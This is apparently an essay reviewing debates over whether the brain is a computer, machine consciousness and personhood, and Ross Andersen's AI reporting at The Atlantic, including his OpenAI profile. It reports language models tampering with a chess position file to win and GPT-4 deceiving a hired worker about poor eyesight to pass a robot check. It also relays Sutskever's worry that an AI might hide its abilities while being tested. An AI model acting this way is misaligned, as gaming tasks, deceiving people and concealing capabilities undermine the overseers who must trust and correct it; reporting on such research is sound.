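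Jeffrey Shallit, who teaches algorithms at Waterloo in Canada, replied a day after the essay appeared, in Freethought Blogs' *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016). Shallit had never seen a crystal of the mineral fletcherite and could not draw one, but he could draw a rough dollar bill. He argued that something in his head had to account for the difference, and he saw no reason not to call it stored information. The blogger PZ Myers, in Freethought Blogs' *What is a “computer”?* (2016), described changing money in Seoul. The colours, portrait and denominations were unfamiliar, yet he knew at once that he was holding money. His brain evidently kept a web of associations rather than a photograph, and someone drawing from such a web would get the details wrong, as Hyun did.

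Epstein comes close to conceding this in his account of the changed brain. Artificial neural networks make the difficulty worse for him because, as Shallit pointed out, they spread what they learn about a face across the whole network and keep no copy in any one place. Such a network stores nothing by the dollar-bill test, even though it runs on a computer.

Epstein's other example, catching a fly ball in baseball, is better. A fielder could in principle estimate the force and angle of the hit, work out the ball's path and run to where it will land. Michael McBeath and his colleagues proposed in 1995 that fielders simply keep moving so that the ball stays in a constant visual relationship with home plate and the background. Epstein called this "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms", and Shallit retorted that it is an algorithm, and an elegant one. Shallit was right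 to call it an algorithm, but the finding still matters because it suggests that the brain can do without an internal model that many people would have assumed it needed. However, the method works only because the fielder can see the ball. The student at the blackboard has no bill to look at, so the student's brain must have kept something about it.

In July 2016 David Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complained that Epstein had confused mathematics, mathematical models and metaphors. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) reported his argument that information, in the technical sense, is a reduction of uncertainty, and that engineers rely on this when they build hearing implants that connect to the nervous system. That is good evidence that brains process information in this sense, though it leaves open how much they have in common with a machine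 that runs programs. The same article mentions "Robert Epstein's Empty Essay", a reply in which Sergio Graziosi, a neuroscientist turned software engineer, judged "virtually every key passage" mistaken.

One commenter under Shallit's post defended Epstein by arguing that he never denied that the brain is a computer in the mathematician's sense, and only warned scientists against picturing it as a desktop machine. Most of Epstein's critics would accept that warning. But it can't support his conclusion that nobody will ever download a mind, which he based partly on the claim that a brain contains no software to copy. His better reason for doubt was that copying a mind might require the state of all 86 billion neurons, their connections and perhaps the person's life history.

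Both readers who liked the essay and readers it angered helped spread it. The education writer Downes (2016), in *The empty brain*, begged people who theorise about learning to read it. *The brain is NOT a computer* (2016), on the religious site Patheos, repeated its conclusion without disputing it, and the blogger at Joho the Blog largely agreed in *The brain is not a computer and the world is not information*. Eklavya, an Indian education organisation, hosts the full text. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) ran an excerpt, but in a column that collects its members' media appearances, so the excerpt is weak evidence of what psychologists thought.

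Approving notices of Epstein's essay tend to offer just a quotation and a recommendation, while hostile ones are long and kept appearing for months. In October 2016, Still Drinking's *That Fucking Empty Brain Article* disputed the essay line by line. Anger probably did more than approval to keep the essay in circulation, although it has sympathetic scholarly readers too. *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* cites Epstein for the possibility that the brain does not process information in the computational sense.

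In 2019, Aeon published an essay by Kevin Lande that made the opposite case. SelfAwarePatterns' *The brain is a computer, but what is a computer?* (2019) praises the essay and quotes its main idea. Lande treats "the brain computes X" as a formula in which researchers replace X with something specific to get a precise hypothesis they can test. Epstein had written that the computer metaphor produced few insights, if any, in half a century. Lande answered that a number of these hypotheses now have strong support.

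### Which minds would count?

A machine might compute everything a brain does and still feel nothing. In "Conscious exotica", which Aeon published in October 2016, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan mapped possible minds by their likeness to ours and their capacity for consciousness. A very capable AI could be low on both. Something conscious but utterly unlike us would be hard even to identify, and Shanahan thought people would need to find ways to engage with it before they could justifiably call it conscious.

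The philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel wanted safeguards in place before anyone settles such questions. Their short 2019 Aeon piece, "AIs should have the same ethical protections as animals", proposes overseeing AI research that might create something able to suffer, with committees like those that review university experiments on animals. But theories of consciousness range from those that attribute experience to fairly simple systems to those that deny it to nearly any machine, so a committee would have no agreed test to apply.

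By Deutsch's standard, an artificial mouse that felt pain but had no ideas would not be a person, though he allowed that there can be reasons to protect such creatures from harm. Basl and Schwitzgebel's approach fits better with how most people think about animals, because we decide that kicking a dog is wrong without asking whether the dog can explain anything.

### Souls for machines

Wolfendale returned to personhood in "Geist in the machine" (19 March 2026). He thinks the argument over AI repeats one from the Industrial Revolution, when some thinkers wanted to run society like a machine and the Romantics feared for whatever makes us human. He calls one side of today's argument "naive rationalists" and includes Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent voice on AI risk. They think machines differ from people mainly in degree, and that more data and computing power will close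 the gap. The other side, "pop romantics" such as the linguist Emily Bender and the writer Ted Chiang, believe that machines will always lack something, perhaps emotion, imagination or a living body.

He uses Deutsch's 2019 chapter against the rationalists. Yudkowsky holds that a reasoner should give each hypothesis a probability and use Bayes's rule to update it as evidence comes in. But updating can't supply a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, such as general relativity before Einstein.

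Wolfendale also criticizes Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from the 1960s that LessWrong readers had faulted Deutsch for ignoring. An ideal learner would run every possible program, discard those whose output didn't match its observations, and put more trust in the shorter programs that remain. No computer can do this, partly because Turing proved that there is no general way to tell which programs will never finish. Defenders of the method accept this and call it an ideal to approximate. Wolfendale's deeper objection is that the method only predicts strings of ones and zeros, and never produces a concept, such as water or a planet, that a thinker could later revise. This is a strong objection to Solomonoff induction as a model of thought, but it has less force against the networks that engineers build.

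He criticizes the romantics about as harshly, who insist that creative leaps can't follow rules but don't explain where the leaps come from. Drawing on Kant and Hegel, he argues that freedom is what makes people special, and he divides it into three abilities. Wisdom includes seeing that a problem needs restating, creativity is inventing new rules, and autonomy is questioning one's own motives. A machine could have wisdom and creativity without autonomy, but only autonomy would make it a person.

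Some judgements in the Aeon essay have dated quickly. Wolfendale wrote that AI could not yet replace human enquiry, but within months AI was settling problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. He also remarked that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, would never think to flip the board or bribe a judge. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models did something close to this when told to beat a strong chess program. They tampered with the file that recorded the position.

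His case against fears of extinction is weak as well. People can already improve themselves, he says, "and we clearly aren't gods". But people can't copy themselves or rewrite their own brains, the abilities that worry those he is answering. He is more convincing when he doubts that every agent must maximise some fixed quantity, since humans plainly don't.

Wolfendale also considers why anyone should build a machine with a soul. He fears that if machines without preferences of their own make our art and our decisions, we will lose our part in the pursuit of truth and beauty. His remedy is to create equals, whom he calls "Children by any other name". This is an odd proposal from an admirer of Kant, who held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Creating persons to rescue us from alienation looks uncomfortably like doing that, unless they are also free to refuse that role. Fourteen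 years earlier, Deutsch had compared programming an AGI to raising a child, but he was warning people who might enslave one, whereas Wolfendale is arguing that we should create them.

So far the essay has spread mostly through recommendations. (Roughly) Daily's *I tend to think that most fears about A.I. are best understood* shared a discussion of it from Patrick Tanguay's newsletter, Sentiers.

Other magazines now compete with Aeon for this subject. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, wrote "The real problem" for Aeon in 2016, about how to explain consciousness. His essay on machines, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, won the Berggruen Institute's 2025 essay prize and then appeared in the institute's magazine, Noema. In it he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive and not on computation alone, which would rule out feeling in any ordinary computer, however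 intelligent. Chiang published an essay on conscious AI in The Atlantic in June 2026.

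## How did Ross Andersen report on AI at The Atlantic?

In March 2012, six months before Aeon published its first essays online, The Atlantic ran Ross Andersen's interview with Nick Bostrom on whether people underestimate the risk of human extinction. Andersen then wrote "Omens" for Aeon and became its deputy editor, and in 2015 he joined The Atlantic's staff. He has since written there about AI surveillance in China and about AI and nuclear weapons, and in 2023 he wrote a long profile of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reporters later uncovered a conflict inside OpenAI that the profile had missed.

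### Before and after Aeon

The 2012 interview already contained much of "Omens". In *Human Extinction*, a condensed text of his answers, Bostrom (2012) named machine intelligence and molecular nanotechnology as possible sources of new weapons. He also said that the risk from nature is low and that a huge number of future lives are at stake, and both points reappeared in "Omens". The science site io9 summarised the interview in Gizmodo's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* and directed readers to the full version.

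Lifeboat Foundation's biography *Ross D. Andersen* dates from his time as science editor of the Los Angeles Review of Books, his job before Aeon. It calls him a correspondent for The Atlantic and lists articles on automated surveillance and on cyber and drone warfare. He had therefore begun this line of reporting before he joined Aeon, but Aeon gave him room to write at length. In The Open Notebook's *A Day in the Life of Ross Andersen* (2016), he said he had made his name there with "(very) long essays". He added that shorter work at The Atlantic had been a relief, but that he missed thinking about one subject for months. His reputation for long essays may well have helped him get his job at The Atlantic.

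Ross Andersen oversaw The Atlantic's science, technology and health sections as a senior editor, according to WCSJ2017's *Ross Andersen*, a conference biography, so he probably influenced AI coverage that doesn't carry his name. He arrived in June 2015 and was promoted more than four years later, according to Thompson's *Ross Andersen tapped as The Atlantic deputy editor*. Grabien's *PERSON*, a later profile, describes him as a staff writer and former deputy editor. Besides his work on AI, Longform lists his features on animal minds, the first people in the Americas and a Chinese telescope that searches for alien signals.

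### Surveillance in China

Andersen (2020), in *The Panopticon Is Already Here*, described how Xi Jinping was using AI to tighten his government's control and exporting the technology to other regimes. He had reported from China, where people glared at him when he bought coffee by card in a fashionable part of Beijing, because nearly everyone there pays by phone. The phones log those payments along with searches and websites. Andersen explained that a new rule had made telecom companies scan the face of anyone who signed up for service, which let the authorities connect the records to a particular face.

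*China Is Building A Real-Time, AI Surveillance State Autocracy* (Low, 2020), a blogger's condensed version, includes the claim that China's system recognises people in masks 95% of the time. That figure means little without the rate of false matches. If a system searching for one suspect wrongly matched only one person in a thousand, it would still pick out more than a million people in a country of China's size. Much of the warning also concerns what the technology could do once the state had connected its parts.

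Six months later, Bostrom and van der Merwe asked in their Aeon essay whether surveillance of everyone might one day save civilisation. Andersen had described the people most likely to run such a system.

### Keeping AI away from nuclear launches

In *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* (May 2023), Andersen called for a global agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. His best evidence was a war game that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution had designed in 2018. It had been played 115 times, and the players included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. In the game, an enemy is considering a first strike, and a new cyberweapon may be able to cut the American president off from the nuclear forces. Some players let officers at the missile sites decide whether to fire. Others, surprisingly often, wanted to automate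 the launch completely.

A real government might be tempted for the same reason. In the age of bombers, a president had an hour or more of warning. Intercontinental missiles cut that to less than 30 minutes, submarine-launched missiles cut it to 15 or less, and hypersonic missiles could halve it again. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to retaliate if its leaders were killed. If Moscow went silent in a crisis, a machine would check for flashes and radiation above the city and, if it found them, launch the remaining missiles. In 2019 two American defence academics proposed an AI version for the United States.

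Andersen's main worry is that nobody could be sure what task an automated launch system had learned. Researchers had taught one AI a game in which players find keys and open treasure chests. When the engineers changed the game so that there were more keys than chests, the AI began collecting keys it couldn't use. A new weapon or defence might change a launch system's behaviour just as abruptly. If two countries automated their launch systems, a mistake by one system could trigger the other's preparations before anyone stepped in.

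AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that political leaders trust their own judgement far too much to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. It adds that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping easily agreed not to allow this because neither would have considered it. But Schneider's players feared that their orders wouldn't get through, and even a leader who trusts their own judgement over a machine's can fear that. The game is weaker evidence of what a president would do, since it was short and players seldom explained how the automation would work.

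It is less clear where Andersen's ban would stop. He acknowledges that the American early-warning system already uses AI, and he worries that even an AI that only summarized a crisis could sway a president. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes a narrower proposal, which calls for meaningful human control over nuclear decisions but recognizes benefits in using AI for maintenance and planning. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that former heads of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, also want a human in the loop. But the speaker thought the real issue was that a human with 15 minutes and one source of information may be in control only formally.

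A nuclear watchdog group reposted Andersen's article the month it appeared. The later agreement between Biden and Xi resembles part of what he wanted, but no evidence connects it to him.

### Inside OpenAI

Andersen (2023) had far more access for the profile published online as *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* and in the September issue as *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI*. He visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in April and joined Altman for part of a tour of Asia. They talked in San Francisco and Singapore, and in Seoul Andersen sat with the executive team while Altman spoke to a packed ballroom. Andersen also interviewed the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and several employees who had worked on GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT.

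The profile opens with Altman talking about a dangerous AI that OpenAI had built but would never release. He wouldn't say exactly what it did. Andersen later gives it as an example of misalignment, in which a system's aims differ from those its makers intended. Readers can't tell from this how dangerous it was. The story also flatters OpenAI, which comes across as brilliant enough to build the AI and responsible enough to withhold it.

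Andersen's passages on GPT-4 are more useful because people describe what they saw. About 50 outside testers spent months trying to make the model misbehave, and before OpenAI corrected it, it would explain how to make explosives at home. The Alignment Research Center, an independent group, told GPT-4 to gain power and become hard to shut down. When a website's test for robots blocked it, it asked a hired worker for help and claimed to have poor eyesight. It did not try to copy itself. The exchange with the worker shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone to complete a task, but not that it would seek power without being told to, since the testers had supplied that goal.

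Altman defended releasing ChatGPT early by saying that people need time to get used to a powerful new intelligence. He said OpenAI could have worked in private for another five years and produced something "jaw-dropping", but the public would have been unprepared. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because governments did start paying attention. But Andersen also reports that ChatGPT's success led investors and large companies in America and China to put tens of billions of dollars into similar systems. An early release that speeds up competitors may leave society with less time to adapt, and Andersen never raises this objection with Altman in the profile.

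Andersen explains well how the models learn. A network completing "The day after Wednesday is" might begin by guessing "purple". It compares its guess with the right answer, "Thursday", and adjusts its internal connections. After a huge number of corrections, its predictions become good. In 2017 an OpenAI researcher, Alec Radford, trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The network developed a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had trained it to do so. A Harvard student later trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal map of the board.

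These examples don't settle whether such models understand anything. The profile includes Emily Bender's view that GPT-4 is a "stochastic parrot", which mimics patterns among symbols without understanding what they stand for. Altman replied that critics would have to admit the brain does the same. Andersen points out that this is hard to evaluate because nobody has a nearly complete theory of the brain. The Othello result is evidence against the claim that a model learns only surface patterns, at least in a small domain with fixed rules.

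Most of Andersen's account of what might go wrong came from Sutskever, who compared a powerful AI to an 18-year-old leaving for college, whose parents can't know which lessons will last. The AI might misapply its goal as the world changed, or come to dislike the goal. If it realised that people were testing it, it might hide its abilities and behave differently once it was strong. Sutskever hoped researchers would learn to find a concept inside a network and direct the system towards that concept, but admitted that they didn't know how.

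### What the profile missed

Andersen noticed that Sutskever had turned to safety research, but not that he was losing faith in Altman. Karen Hao reported this in The Atlantic in May 2025, in an article adapted from her book *Empire of AI* and quoted at length in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* Her account draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to her sources, by mid-2023 Sutskever thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making sound safety decisions impossible. The board dismissed Altman that November and reinstated him within five days, after most employees threatened to leave.

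The New Yorker published a longer investigation in 2026, which one of its writers discusses in Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. It describes memos that Sutskever sent to fellow board members in the autumn of 2023, alleging that Altman had misled executives and the board, including about safety procedures. In one disputed episode in December 2022, before Andersen's first visit, Altman reportedly told the board that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, but when a director asked for the documents, she learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. Altman's allies have long dismissed the accusations against him, and OpenAI kept him as chief executive after a law firm's review.

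The investigation also followed up a promise that Andersen had reported. OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to Sutskever's work on preventing misalignment. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that the team got between 1% and 2%. OpenAI disputes this. Andersen could hardly have checked a pledge that was only weeks old, but a reader of the profile would have taken it as evidence of how seriously the company treated the problem.

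Some of what Andersen missed would have been very hard to get. He was at OpenAI in April, and Hao dates Sutskever's loss of faith to later, in the middle of the year. An executive whom the company has made available to a reporter is also unlikely to criticise his boss. Farrow thinks people have become much more willing to talk about Altman's honesty. The New Yorker's reporters spoke with Altman more than a dozen times, but they also interviewed over a hundred other people and obtained internal documents. Andersen's access did not harm his reporting, but he needed more sources who did not depend on that access.

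Altman told Andersen that jobs would "definitely" disappear, that in a properly functioning world AGI should be a project of governments, and that the chance of an existential calamity was closer to 0.5% than to 50%. These statements have lasting value because anyone can now hold Altman to them. On technical progress, OpenAI's staff turned out to be more accurate than the outsiders who expected further training to bring diminishing returns.

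Andersen did show some scepticism. He noted that more than 99% of OpenAI's staff worked for its for-profit arm, and that Altman risked little in America by calling for regulation. He thought Altman seemed sincere, which the later reporting makes harder to accept. But he concluded that no person or company should control such a technology, however good their intentions, and the accusations against Altman strengthen that conclusion.

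After the profile, The Atlantic signed a deal that let OpenAI train models on the magazine's archive. The Atlantic's chief executive defended the deal in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024). The magazine still published Hao's much harsher article a year later.

Other reporters also got close to Altman in 2023. *What Does OpenAI Really Want* follows him through a day of talks in London, and New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) asked how much anyone knew about him. It is hard to say how much books and scholars have drawn on Andersen's profile. The blogger Detlaf picked out the passage about working in private for five more years in *An Interesting Quote from Sam Altman*, but that shows only that Altman's argument spread.

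### Philosophers and executives

FHI's main ideas appear in the profile, though it mentions neither Bostrom nor his institute. OpenAI's founders wanted to build a superintelligence, and its staff feared a system with slightly wrong goals. Sutskever worried that an AI might behave well only while it was weak, a possibility Bostrom had called the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. FHI's researchers had warned Andersen against imagining a superintelligence as a clever person, but Sutskever's comparison to a college student encourages that. Elsewhere in the profile, he avoids this mistake by describing future AI as an automated organisation with the power of 50 Apples or Googles.

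For "Omens", Andersen had to understand a philosopher's argument and explain it well. Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013) praised the essay as a feature on Bostrom's ideas, and anyone who doubted those ideas could look up his papers. The same method works less well on a company, where the important facts may be in unreleased systems, contracts and private messages. While still at Aeon, Andersen said in a podcast interview that he found scientists refreshing because they were candid, unlike politicians or most business people.

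Warnings can also serve a commercial purpose when they come from someone selling the product. One commenter under the Slashdot item accused Altman of warning of danger as marketing. Marketing can't be the whole explanation, because he had expressed similar fears in private emails to Elon Musk in 2015, although he was also seeking Musk's support for what became OpenAI. A reporter can't establish whether Altman is sincere just by asking him.

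### His work in 2026

Andersen's recent articles deal with what AI is already doing. His February article, *AI Is Getting Scary Good at Making Predictions*, covered forecasting tournaments, where elite players estimate the chances of events such as coups. Dan Gardner, who writes about forecasting, called it a good article and built on it in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*. Later in the year, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* accepted developers' reports that their systems were beating prediction markets, but allowed that one developer's stock market profits might be luck.

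A month before the forecasting piece, Andersen had published "Science Is Drowning in AI Slop", which Gary Price (2026) shared on a library news site on 22 January. Gizmodo's *Despair-Inducing Analysis Shows AI Eroding the Reliability of Science Publishing* retold one of its examples, in which someone faking cancer research can ask an AI for a dull paper on how a tumour cell interacts with a single protein, because a claimed breakthrough would attract more scrutiny. *AI Slop Worsens the Degenerative Spiral of Biology Research* (2026), a post by a blogger who had been accusing academic science of deceit since 2021, used the article as "Exhibit A".
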